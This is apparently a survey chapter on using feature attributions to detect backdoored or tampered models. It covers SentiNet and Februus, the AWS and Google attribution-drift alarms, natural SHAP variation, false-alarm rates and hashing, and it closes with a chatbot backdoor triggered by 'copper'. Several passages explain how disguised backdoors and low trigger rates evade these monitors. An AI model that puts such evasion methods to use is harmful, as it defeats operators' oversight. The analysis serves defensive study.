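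The pasting test failed because the map no longer pointed to the trigger. The overlap between the suspect region and the trigger was about 0.7 for ordinary backdoors at SentiNet's usual setting, but 0.01 or less for the disguised ones. Februus failed for the same reason. It reduced the success rate of an ordinary backdoor to 6.3%, but the disguised backdoors still succeeded at least 99% of the time. The disguise had little effect on accuracy, so a customer's validation test would probably not have revealed it.

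These experiments show that a supplier who controls the training and expects SentiNet can defeat it with little loss of accuracy. They do not show that SentiNet is useless against an attacker who can only put a sticker on a road sign. An operator could avoid using the saliency map by pasting each part of the picture in turn onto clean pictures. With a 7 by 7 grid and 100 clean pictures, that would take 4,900 runs of the network per input, not counting any noise tests, and could still miss a trigger that straddled several cells.

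Noppel and colleagues observed that a disguised backdoor changed the network's weights more than an ordinary one did. This could help an operator detect the backdoor if they have the earlier weights, expect a legitimate update and know how much such updates normally change the weights. But Noppel and colleagues warn that large changes don't guarantee detection.

They also found that fooling one attribution method generally did not fool another. An operator could therefore choose the method after receiving the network, or use several and check whether they disagree.

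### Combining several attribution methods

Rieger and Hansen had already tested an average of several methods in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020), using 100 manipulated pictures without backdoors. The averaged map had a correlation of 0.54 with the attacker's intended map, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for the individual methods' maps. Averaging worked better than switching to another method, even though the average included the method under attack.

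*Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (2023) also combines several attribution methods, but it trains detectors on the resulting maps to recognise adversarial examples. Neither experiment tests a network that its supplier has built to evade the combined methods.

Noppel tested this with the plain gradient, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, which builds a similar map from relevance scores. Again, a disguise prepared for one method generally did not work on the others, although there was some carry-over between Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM. But a single network could defeat all three methods at once, and its backdoor still worked. Noppel argues that an attacker cannot know which method the operator will use and probably cannot prepare for every possibility. For this protection to work, the operator must keep the choice secret and have methods different enough that a disguise against some of them fails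 on the rest.

Adding noise did not solve the problem. Noise in the pictures began to reduce accuracy at a tenth of the level that began to disrupt the backdoor. SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies of a picture, only slightly weakened a disguise prepared for the plain gradient. When the attacker prepared for SmoothGrad, the disguise worked fully again, and accuracy on clean pictures was about 89% to 90%, compared with 91.9% for the original network. A customer would notice that loss only if they knew what accuracy to expect from an untampered network.

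SentiNet could also combine methods by running the pasting test on the region that each map marks, instead of averaging the maps. A harmless region would usually pass, so an attacker would have to hide the trigger from every method used. Three methods would roughly triple the number of pasting tests. If each had a false alarm rate of 4.8%, the combined rate could reach 14.4% in the worst case, where no two methods raised a false alarm on the same picture.

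## Attribution drift alarms in commercial model monitoring

Amazon and Google sell alarms that combine the attributions of many inputs and compare the result with an earlier reference, whereas SentiNet checks one picture at a time. Amazon's alarm is part of SageMaker Model Monitor, which checks models that run on Amazon's cloud, and Google's is part of its Vertex AI platform. Both are mainly for models that use tables of data, such as loan applications.

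*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes a service that Amazon launched in December 2019 to detect changes in input data. Amazon added alarms for bias and attribution drift a year later. Attributions are attractive for monitoring because they can be computed without knowing the true outcomes. A lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower repays, but can compute SHAP scores as soon as the application arrives.

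Amazon's cloud business, AWS, closed Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can still use it, but AWS will not add new features, according to *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*. The ready-made replacements listed there mostly monitor input data and accuracy. For attribution drift, AWS's *Clarify availability change* advises customers to run SHAP themselves on a schedule. Google still offers attribution monitoring. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* lists it as a feature of the service's newest version, which is in preview.

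### How Amazon's score works

Amazon's alarm uses the normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, a measure that search engine developers use to check whether the best results come first. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the calculation. The monitor first computes an overall SHAP score for each feature on the training data, and another on recent live data. It then lists the features in order of their live scores, but gives each one its training score. It divides the score in position i by log₂(i + 1), so that lower positions count for less, and adds up the results:

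DCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

Here f′ᵢ is the feature in position i on live data, and a is its training score. The same sum with the features in their training order gives the ideal value, iDCG, and

NDCG = DCG / iDCG

If the order hasn't changed, the NDCG is 1. The monitor raises an alert if it falls below 0.90.

Suppose a lender's model has training scores of 10 for income, 6 for debt and 1 for loan purpose. The divisors for the first three positions are 1, 1.585 and 2, so the ideal sum is 10/1 + 6/1.585 + 1/2, or 14.286. If debt overtakes income on live data, the sum becomes 6/1 + 10/1.585 + 1/2, or 12.809. The NDCG is 12.809/14.286 = 0.897, just low enough for an alert. With training scores of 10, 8 and 1, the same swap gives 14.809/15.547 = 0.953 and no alert, because the top two scores are closer together.

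AWS's example is a college admissions model with training scores of 0.70 for the SAT, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank. The order is reversed on live data, which gives an NDCG of 0.69. This is the lowest score possible for these three features, so 0.90 is only about a third of the way down from 1 to the minimum.

Only the order of the live scores affects the result. If the live scores for income and debt are 8.01 and 7.99, the NDCG is 1, but swapping them lowers it to 0.897. A tiny change can therefore cause an alert, while a large one that preserves the order may go unnoticed. The next table adds a fourth feature, postcode, with a training score of zero.

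| Change on live data | NDCG | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Debt overtakes income | 0.897 | Yes |
| Postcode rises to third place | 0.995 | No |
| Postcode rises to second place | 0.940 | No |
| Postcode rises to first place | 0.682 | Yes |

Somebody could replace the lending model with one that relies on postcode more than on anything except income, and the alarm would not go off. The score would fall too little to trigger it, because moving postcode into second place only pushes debt and loan purpose down one position each.

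An alert also doesn't identify the feature responsible. The sample message in AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* contains only the overall score, 0.764, and the threshold. To find the feature, the operator has to look at the SHAP scores that the monitor publishes for each one.

Nigenda and colleagues do not explain why they chose 0.90. They tested the bias alarm on census data, running it 100 times at each of several sample sizes, and found it almost always right with about 2,000 records. They report no such test of the attribution alarm, so its detection rate and false alarm rate are unknown even for ordinary drift.

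### Google's threshold for each feature

In *Monitoring feature attributions*, Taly and Sato (2021) describe an alarm at Google in October 2019. An engineer who worked on models that recommend content to billions of users got an alert that one feature had suddenly lost importance. The model's accuracy had also dropped sharply. Another team supplied the feature, and an infrastructure migration had left it missing for many inputs. After the engineer retrained the model, two other features took over and accuracy recovered.

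The Vertex AI alarm compares each feature's average absolute attribution with its average on the training data or in an earlier period. Customers can set a separate threshold for each feature. The difference is in the same units as the model's output because attributions are too. If postcode's average rises from 0 to 7 points on a lender's 100-point scale, any threshold below 7 will trigger the alarm, whatever postcode's rank among the features. Google's measure is therefore better suited than the NDCG to detecting the replaced lending model.

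Averaging absolute attributions hides changes of direction. If a tampered model adds 5 points for a feature wherever the old model subtracted 5, the feature's average absolute attribution stays the same. A monitor that also tracked signed averages might detect this, but positive and negative attributions can cancel out when a feature raises some applicants' scores and lowers others'.

### Shifts that single-feature tests miss

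The simplest way to monitor data is to check each feature separately, but this can miss changes in the correlation between features. In an example from *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) trained a model to predict the product of two features that were uncorrelated in the training data. In the new data, their correlation was 0.2, but each feature's distribution was unchanged.

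With 50,000 samples from each dataset, a standard statistical test showed no significant difference in either feature (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60). The same test on the SHAP values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. The SHAP values differ because each feature's SHAP value is ideally half the product of the two features. The average product of two standardised features equals their correlation, so the average SHAP value is half the correlation and rises from 0 to 0.1.

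Taly and Sato point out that this advantage depends on the model. If a model simply adds its features together, each attribution depends on only one feature, so checking attributions one by one can miss the same changes in correlation.

Attributions can also prevent false alarms. When Mougan Navarro shifted a feature that was unrelated to the target, the input test detected a change, but the SHAP values and predictions did not differ significantly.

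He calls a change in the distribution of attributions an explanation shift. His detector is a classifier trained to distinguish the SHAP values of new data from those of held-out data. An AUROC near 0.5 means it can't. The detector uses more information than the NDCG, which he included in his comparisons. The table shows the correlation between each monitor's output and the size of the shift, where 1 is perfect. In the two "new group" columns, the shift was a growing share of people from a group absent from the training data.

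| Monitor | Changing correlation | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shift detector | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| NDCG of attributions | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Separate tests on input features | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Distance between predictions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Mougan Navarro attributes the NDCG's poor results to its reliance on rankings, which don't directly show how much the values have changed. But the last row weakens the case for attributions in general, because comparing the model's predictions before and after, which needs no SHAP calculation, did nearly as well as the explanation shift detector in all three tests. The detector's clearer advantage is that it shows which features are behind the change.

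Monitoring feature attributions can also detect shifts that leave the distribution of predictions unchanged. In one example, a model adds two features, the first between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. The new data swap the two ranges. The distribution of the sums stays the same, but the SHAP values change. The correct answer is still the sum, so the model is just as accurate and an alarm would be false.

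### Harmless shifts and silent failures

In *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) make this objection to both commercial systems, arguing that it is unclear when a change in attributions reliably signals a loss of accuracy. An important feature can shift without harming performance if the model is robust to that shift.

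Taly and Sato give an example in which a model can fail without any change in its attributions, or stay accurate despite large feature drift. The right answer is 1 if exactly one of two features is 1, and 0 otherwise. In the training data the second feature is always 0, so a model that just copies the first feature is always right. If the second feature is always 1 in the live data, the model is always wrong. Because the model ignores the second feature, that feature's attribution stays at zero, and the first feature's attribution doesn't change either. If the live data instead contain only cases where the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, the first feature has drifted a lot, but the model is still always right.

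Decker and colleagues propose attributing the loss of accuracy itself to the input features. Their method matches each new input with its most likely counterpart in the old data, then changes groups of features back to their old values and estimates the effect on the model's error. It uses Shapley values to divide the total effect among the features. Dirt on a camera lens, for instance, would get a high score only where it made the model less accurate. When the correct labels for the new inputs are unavailable, the method has to estimate the error, and Decker and colleagues acknowledge that no method can do this for every possible shift.

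Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, study the opposite failure, in which accuracy falls but attributions barely change. They trained random forests and boosted trees on five datasets, then added random noise to the test data or rescaled it. They compared the models' most important features before and after, ranking them with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees.

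In the clearest case, noise reduced a random forest's AUROC on synthetic data from 0.947 to 0.846, but the top five features stayed in the same order and only one of the top ten changed. An NDCG alarm would not have gone off, because the score cannot fall below 0.90 with 20 features and so little change near the top of the ranking. Google's measure might have done better if the sizes of the attributions changed, but comparing ranks doesn't show whether they did.

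When Zafar and colleagues altered age and race in the COMPAS data, a random forest's accuracy for the protected group fell only from 64% to 60%, but its false positive rate rose from 38% to 70% for that group and from 10% to 36% for the privileged group. Age was not among TreeSHAP's top five features before or after the alteration, so an auditor who looked only at those five would have missed any change in age's attribution.

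Some of the other cases are less damaging to SHAP than Zafar and colleagues suggest. On a survey of consumer spending, noise changed neither the random forest's top five features nor its AUROC, which stayed at 0.870. A classifier trained to distinguish old data from new raised an alarm and TreeSHAP did not, but an operator who cares about harm to the model could reasonably prefer TreeSHAP's result.

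Zafar and colleagues' framework, FMMO, combines four signals and recommends an audit if any of them indicates a change. It recommended an audit in all 22 conditions, but every condition involved some drift, so an alarm that was always on would have got the same result. The researchers acknowledge that they focused on detecting drift and that false alarms need further testing.

### New customers or a new model

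These systems are designed to detect changes in the data while the model stays the same. Nigenda and colleagues give examples such as a holiday rental model trained before a pandemic, a measurement that switches from feet to inches, and a lender that makes age optional on its application form. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* lists common causes of attribution drift, including seasonal changes, a different mix of users, and updates to another model that supplies a feature. Neither source discusses tampering as a cause.

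Tampering can change attributions in exactly the same way as a change in applicants. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. If debt has a weight of 0.2 and applicants' debts are on average 30 units from the mean, its average absolute attribution is 6. Doubling the weight to 0.4 raises this to 12, but so does a new group of applicants whose debts are on average 60 units from the mean, and an alarm based only on this figure can't distinguish the two causes.

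Attributions can shift substantially without any tampering. Mougan Navarro trained models on Californian census data from 2014 and applied them to 2018 data from each US state and Puerto Rico. For income prediction, the explanation shift was smallest for California and largest for Puerto Rico, mainly because of the place of birth feature. Zafar and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model on consumer spending from 2017 to 2019 and tested it on 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Only one of the model's top three features kept its rank.

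Taly and Sato recommend monitoring the input data too, which can narrow down the cause. If the attribution of debt doubles while applicants' debts look the same as before, new customers are a less likely explanation. They are still possible, because a change in how debt correlates with other features can also change its attribution. To settle the question, the operator can run a trusted copy of the old model on the same recent applications, with the same settings and background data, and compare the attributions.

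A legitimate retraining also changes the model, as the rise of the two replacement features at Google shows. An operator who resets the reference after each retraining will stop the resulting alerts, but any tampering that happened at the same time will become part of the new reference.

### How averages hide a backdoor

Suppose the lending model scores applications from 0 to 100, and its average absolute attributions are 10 for income, 6 for debt and 1 for loan purpose. A backdoor makes it approve any application with a certain unusual loan purpose. On those applications, loan purpose has an attribution of 60, which anyone who looked at one of them would notice. The table shows what happens to the average over 100,000 applications if nothing else changes. The fourth column assumes that the operator sets an alarm like Google's at a threshold of 1 point.

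| Applications with the trigger | Average for loan purpose | Rank | Change above 1 point | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.006 | 3 | No | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 1.59 | 3 | No | 1.000 |
| 5,000 | 3.95 | 3 | Yes | 1.000 |
| 10,000 | 6.90 | 2 | Yes | 0.954 |
| 16,000 | 10.44 | 1 | Yes | 0.722 |

Each triggered application adds 59 points to the total, so the average rises by 59 times the share of applications with the trigger. The 1-point alarm goes off when that share passes about 1.7%. The NDCG falls below 0.90 only when loan purpose overtakes income, at a share of about 15.3%. A fraudster who wants ten loans would need a share far below either limit.

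Comparing whole distributions of attributions doesn't solve the problem. If ten of the 100,000 applications have unmistakably abnormal SHAP values and the rest look normal, even a perfect explanation shift detector has an AUROC of only 0.50005.

Google's customers can also save money by analysing only a sample of requests. At a sampling rate of 10%, there is a 35% chance that the sample contains none of the ten triggered applications. An alarm on single inputs avoids the dilution, but it would miss all ten if it ran only on such a sample.

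Shorter periods make a burst of triggers easier to detect. Amazon's monitor works in hourly batches. If all ten triggered applications arrive in an hour with 500 applications, the average for loan purpose rises by 1.18 points, enough to pass the 1-point threshold, although the NDCG would still be 1. An attacker who knew about the hourly check could submit one application a day. Averages over small batches also vary more by chance, which leads to more false alarms.

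## How much attributions vary when nothing is wrong

An alarm's threshold has to be higher than natural variation, the differences between attributions that arise without an attack. Amazon's drift alarm goes off below an NDCG of 0.90 and Google lets customers pick a number, but nobody can judge such a threshold without knowing how much a harmless model's attributions vary. Attributions can vary because the operator reruns SHAP, retrains the model, switches to another type of model or uses another attribution method.

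### Running SHAP again on the same model

Hwang and colleagues kept a trained model fixed and computed SHAP scores for every test case five times, drawing 100 new background records each time. Tutorials for the SHAP software commonly use samples of this size. The table shows the results for a transformer, a type of neural network, trained on each of three datasets. The Diabetes dataset contains medical records, and Give Me Some Credit contains records of borrowers, 6.7% of whom fell seriously behind on their payments.

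| Dataset | Test cases | Top feature differed between two runs | Top feature differed somewhere in the five runs | Set of top three features differed between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% | 49% |

Hwang and colleagues also averaged each case's scores over the five runs and checked how often the feature with the highest average ranked first in a single run. It ranked first 96% to 97% of the time on German Credit and Diabetes, but only 70.2% on Give Me Some Credit.

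A confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable attribution. The transformer gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. In one of five runs, the top three features were the loan amount, the number of existing credits and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the state of the current account and credit history. The loan amount's score ranged from 0.018 to 0.088, and no feature was in the top three in more than three runs. This applicant is an extreme case, since the median applicant had three features that stayed in the top three in at least four runs.

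Measuring the distance between raw scores revealed almost none of this variation. Hwang and colleagues compared the Euclidean distance between two runs with the distance expected from dividing a total score of 0.4 among the features partly at random. For a dataset with ten features, such as Give Me Some Credit, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.125. Almost no pair of runs exceeded the threshold. Many scores on Give Me Some Credit were close together, so changes far below the threshold could reorder them.

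The two measures also differ partly because of their thresholds. The rank measure counted any change in the top three features as a difference, whereas the Euclidean measure counted only explanations about as far apart as random ones. The insensitivity of raw scores can be an advantage for an alarm. On Give Me Some Credit, scores from 100 random background records differed from scores based on all the training data by an average Euclidean distance of 0.006 to 0.010, depending on the model, so tampering that moved one feature's score by 0.2 would stand out. An alarm based on the top feature would have to distinguish the same tampering from harmless variation, which changes the top feature in 43% of comparisons.

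More background data reduces the noise but takes longer to run. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 49% of comparisons with 100 background records and 19% with 1,600. A single run over the 9,000 cases with 100 records took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, so a run with 1,600 could take over two weeks if the time grows in proportion to the number of records.

A remedy that takes less computation is to save one set of background records and use it for every comparison. Give Me Some Credit has ten features, so Kernel SHAP needs at most 1,024 groups of features, and Hwang and colleagues had it evaluate all of them. The noise on that dataset must therefore have come from the choice of background records, and saved records would remove it. German Credit has 16 features and 65,536 groups, of which SHAP sampled 1,024. Its top three features still differed in roughly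 9% to 13% of comparisons even when the background contained all the training data.

Hwang and colleagues warn that repeatable scores may not be accurate. Replacing the random background records with 100 representative ones made the runs agree closely, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features then differed from those based on all the training data in 78% to 90% of comparisons. This is a serious problem for explaining a refused loan to an applicant, but less of one for a tripwire, which only needs the same calculation to give the same result until the model changes.

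### Retraining on correlated features

Saved background records do not help if the model itself has changed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads show in *The Attribution Impossibility* that harmless retraining can reorder the features, and that no way of ranking them avoids the problem entirely. They consider three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for it is higher.
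- A ranking is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- A ranking is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are so closely correlated that a lender's model can rely on either. One training run produces a model in which income has the higher attribution, and another produces a model in which the debt ratio does. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, and a stable ranking has to put the same one first for both models. Whichever feature that is, the ranking is not faithful to the model in which the other scores higher. So no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

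The proof needs only two models that rank the features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues explain how gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct the remaining errors, produces such models. If two features have a correlation of ρ and a tree has already used one of them, only a share 1 − ρ² of the other's variance is new information. In their idealised model, the feature used first ends up with

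1 / (1 − ρ²)

times the attribution of the other. At a correlation of 0.9, this is 5.3. When they trained real models with one split per tree, the feature used most was ahead by a factor of only about 2, but chance can still decide which feature that is.

Correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. In a dataset of breast tumours, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped 48% of the time across 50 retrained models. Mean area and the mean number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but one is clearly more important, and their order flipped 2% of the time. In loan data from the company Lending Club, Caraker and colleagues found three groups of correlated features and no unstable pairs.

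To find out how common the problem is, they trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

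Caraker and colleagues call 68% conservative because testing 20 models often misses a pair with a true flip rate of about 10%. But the definition is also biased toward finding instability, because one pair is enough to classify a dataset as unstable and large datasets contain many pairs. They calculate that a pair with a true rate of 5% exceeds the limit by chance 7.5% of the time. With 20 such independent pairs, the chance that at least one exceeds the limit is 79%.

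The share of unstable pairs within a dataset is a better guide to how noisy an alarm would be. On the breast tumour data, 162 of 435 pairs were unstable when each retrained model had its own test set, and 102 were unstable when every model had the same one. An operator can therefore remove a good part of the variation by always computing attributions on the same inputs. The rest comes from the models, and it affects individual decisions too. In a simulation of loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, the main reason for rejection differed among 25 retrained models for 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants.

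Neural networks varied more than boosted trees, with 380 of the 435 pairs unstable. SHAP's own sampling did not explain most of this. When Caraker and colleagues reran SHAP 20 times on one fixed network, only 47 pairs were unstable with 50 background records and 18 with 200. On larger datasets, however, Hwang and colleagues found that rerunning SHAP changed the scores more than retraining did. The two results are compatible because the tumour dataset has only 569 records, and Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally mattered more on small datasets. Caraker and colleagues also averaged the scores over many cases before ranking the features, which cancels much of the sampling noise.

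The variation accumulates over repeated updates. In another simulation, Caraker and colleagues retrained a model 50 times, adding a little noise to the data before each round. The rank correlation with the original ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, fell to 0.65 by the tenth round and 0.18 by the 31st. A reference several updates old is therefore little help in judging the newest model.

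### Averaging 25 models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which trains about 25 models with different seeds and averages their attributions. If one model's score has a variance of σ², the average of M independent models has a variance of σ²/M, so 25 models reduce the typical error to a fifth. On artificial data, this cut the flip rate of correlated pairs from 16–19% to 3–4%, and in another experiment to below 1%.

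How many models a pair needs depends on the difference Δ between the two features' true average scores. For a flip rate of 5%, the required number is about

M = 2.71 · σ² / Δ²

where σ² is now the variance of the difference between the two scores from model to model. For the perimeter and area of the tumour cells, Δ is only about 0.15σ, so the formula gives 120 models. With 25 models, the pair still flipped 29.8% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report no flips with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so this may just mean that there was a single average to look at.

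Averaging over more models cannot determine the order of two equally important features, because their average scores converge and any remaining difference is due to chance. DASH therefore reports a tie, which keeps the ranking stable but leaves it incomplete.

A tripwire that ignores the order of tied features can miss tampering that matters. Suppose income and the average wealth of an applicant's neighbourhood are strongly correlated, and the lender's reports treat them as tied. If somebody tampers with the model so that it relies on the neighbourhood instead of income, the alarm will not go off, though the regulator might care about precisely this change.

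An average of 25 models also describes the training procedure rather than the one model the bank uses, so tampering with that model would not change the average of the other 25. For a tripwire, it makes more sense to use the 25 models as a reference for normal variation, as Denain and Steinhardt did with their 12 image networks, and check whether the deployed model falls outside it. Their rule would give a false alarm rate of one in 26, or about 4%. The operator has to train 25 extra models, which is easy for a small credit model and infeasible for a large neural network.

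### Switching to another type of model

A bank may also replace its model with one of a different type, such as boosted trees instead of logistic regression. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how this changes SHAP scores on 24 datasets. It compared attributions from logistic regression and four types of tree model, using only test cases for which all five models predicted the same class.

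In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' attributions was below 0.5. With five features, moving the top one down to fourth place lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.4. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression. The top three features, which are the ones people look at, were not the same in 76.8% of the comparisons. For COMPAS defendants whom boosted trees and logistic regression both classified as high-risk, the main factor was previous convictions in the boosted trees and age in the logistic regression.

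This is partly because a linear model cannot represent interactions, so its SHAP value for one feature doesn't depend on any other feature. A tree model may learn that experience raises income mainly for people with a degree, and then its SHAP value for experience also depends on education. Thackshanaramana proves, under certain assumptions, that more data do not close the gap between the two models' attributions if the true relationship contains interactions.

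The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest. Two models count as making "the same prediction" if they choose the same class, even if one is 51% sure and the other 99%. The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for logistic regression, which can measure slightly different things. When Thackshanaramana applied LIME to both kinds of model on five datasets, the figures were 0.658 and 0.580, compared with 0.676 and 0.415 under SHAP. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximation, which makes all models look more alike.

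A smaller experiment added neural networks.

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share of comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear model and tree model | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural network and tree model | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear model and neural network | 0.509 | 46.9% |

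Another result seems to contradict Caraker and colleagues. Thackshanaramana trained XGBoost boosted-tree models on 20 datasets, then retrained them on the same records with a different random seed. The rank correlation between the two runs' attributions was 1.000 every time, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana concludes that variation from training explains none of the disagreement.

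The likely explanation is that the seed had no effect. XGBoost uses its seed mainly to choose random subsets of records and features for each tree, and by default it uses all of them. Caraker and colleagues found that without this sampling, 50 models with different seeds produced identical rankings. In their survey, each tree used a random 80% of the records and features, so the models differed. Thackshanaramana's main study used default settings, and if this test also used them, it compared each model with an exact copy of itself.

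A perfect correlation under these conditions does not show how stable attributions are after an ordinary update, which usually brings new data. Caraker and colleagues tested the effect of changing the data by fixing the seed, turning off the random subsets and training 50 models on different samples of 80% of the tumour records. Changing the records alone made 45 pairs of features unstable.

An operator normally knows when the bank has switched to another type of model and can compute a new reference. Retraining is a bigger problem for an alarm because it happens more often and looks like a minor change. One way to reduce the noise is to average the rank correlations between several models' attributions for each case, as Thackshanaramana does. When this average was above 0.7, an additional model agreed with the others 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when it was below 0.5. An operator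 could run the alarm only on the more stable cases, but would then miss tampering that affected only the less stable ones.

### Disagreement between methods

Different attribution methods can also give different results for the same model and input. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One recalled a loan refusal where one method showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

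All but one of the 25 said that raw scores from different methods are not comparable. Krishna and colleagues therefore measured agreement by comparing the methods' top features, and the order and signs of those features. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. If LIME's top three are income, debt and age, and SHAP's are debt, income and postcode, feature agreement is two thirds. Rank agreement, which also requires a feature to have the same position in both lists, is zero.

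A comparison of six methods on four datasets found that disagreement was common for every kind of model and data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that the median rank correlation was below 0.5. In a survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the answers described either resolving disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or not knowing how to resolve them.

This weakens one defence against disguised backdoors, which is to run several methods and treat disagreement as a warning. If two methods disagree about half the time on clean models, their disagreement on a suspect model is weak evidence. An operator could still measure how much two methods disagree on a trusted model and look for a change in that figure, but this would require another reference with its own natural variation.

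Attributions for broad groups of features tend to vary less. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examines neural networks that plan delivery routes, retrained with four different seeds. Two retrained networks gave the same stop the highest score only about half the time. They agreed on the most important family of features 95% to 99% of the time for one design, 81% to 89% for others, and about 63% for the least stable. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), correlations computed from the scores of whole image regions also stayed stable when networks were retrained with new seeds. But an alarm based on groups, like one that accepts ties, can't detect a shift within a group.

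### What noise costs an alarm

Suppose an alarm checks every update to a model, and one update in 1,000 is the result of tampering. If the detection rate is d, the false alarm rate is f and the share of tampered updates is p, the share of alarms that are real is

d · p / ( d · p + f · (1 − p) )

With a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, 1,000 updates produce on average 0.95 real alarms and 49.95 false ones. Only about one alarm in 54 is real.

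Whether this is acceptable depends on how often the operator updates its models. A bank that updates one model weekly would take 19 years to reach 1,000 updates, so it would have fewer than three false alarms a year and could investigate each one thoroughly. A company that updates 200 models every day would have about ten false alarms a day, and its staff could easily get used to dismissing them.

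The more attributions vary naturally, the more detections the operator loses by raising the threshold. Suppose distances from the reference are normally distributed with the same spread for clean and tampered updates, but a higher average for tampered ones. Detecting 95% of tampered updates while flagging 5% of clean ones requires the averages to be 3.3 standard deviations apart. If the operator then raises the threshold until only 0.1% of clean updates exceed it, the detection rate falls to 58%, and 37% of the alarms are real. Keeping the detection rate at 95% would require the averages to be 4.7 standard deviations apart. Reducing natural variation, for example by using saved background records or a fixed test set, shrinks the standard deviation and makes smaller changes detectable.

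The operator also has to know which threshold gives a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If they flag only models whose attributions deviate more than those of every clean model, they need 999 clean retrained models for that rate. With fewer, they have to assume a shape for the distribution, and such assumptions are least reliable in the tail, where the threshold lies. An attacker who knows the threshold can also keep the change in attributions just below it.

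### When the weights should not have changed

Between updates, attribution scores can be almost free of noise, because some methods involve no random sampling. Thackshanaramana ran TreeSHAP ten times on the same model and input and got identical scores. Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline and fixed steps should also repeat, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. An operator could store the scores for a few fixed inputs and recompute them every night. This check would raise hardly any false alarms, since any difference larger than rounding means that the weights, the attribution software or the settings have changed.

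A cryptographic hash is better suited than attributions to detecting changes to the weights. It turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single bit of the file produces a different string. With a secure hash function, nobody can feasibly construct an altered file with the same string. The operator stores the string for the approved weights in a safe place and compares it with the string for the weights in use. This takes one pass through the file, needs no test inputs and detects every alteration, including a backdoor that leaves the attributions of all ordinary inputs unchanged. The operator can hash the model's code and the background data in the same way.

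A hash covers only the files that the operator checks, so it doesn't reveal that somebody has redirected customers' requests to another model. Customers who use a supplier's model over the internet can't hash its weights. Attributions don't fill these gaps well. LIME and SHAP compute their scores from the model's outputs on altered copies of an input, so if those outputs are the same as before, the scores must be too. Comparing the outputs directly therefore reveals every change that the scores would, and some that the scores would average away.

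Hashing can't distinguish tampering from a legitimate update, since both change the hash. For some updates, the operator can still check for tampering without attributions. If the training procedure is fully repeatable, an independent team can rerun it with the same data, code and seed and check that the weights have the same hash. This catches any alteration made after training, but a backdoor planted through the training data would reappear. Converting a model to a lower-precision format also changes the hash but should barely change the outputs, so the operator can compare outputs from before and after the conversion on fixed inputs, allowing only a small tolerance.

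Attributions could help most when a supplier delivers a new version of a model that the customer can't reproduce. Many outputs will have changed for good reasons, and the customer wants to know whether the model now relies on something it shouldn't. But new data, a new seed and perhaps a new type of model also shift the attributions of a clean update. To measure how much, the customer would need a set of clean retrained models, which only the supplier can train.

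## Attributions as monitors of language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, whereas a credit model returns a score and an image classifier returns a label. The input features are the tokens of the prompt, and there may be thousands of them. This makes it less clear what an attribution should measure, and calculating one takes more compute.

### One prompt with a trigger word

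Suppose somebody has planted a backdoor in a chatbot. It answers normally unless the prompt contains the word "copper", and then it replies "I cannot help with that." A user types "list three uses for copper wire". The simplest attribution removes one word at a time and measures how much less likely the same reply becomes:

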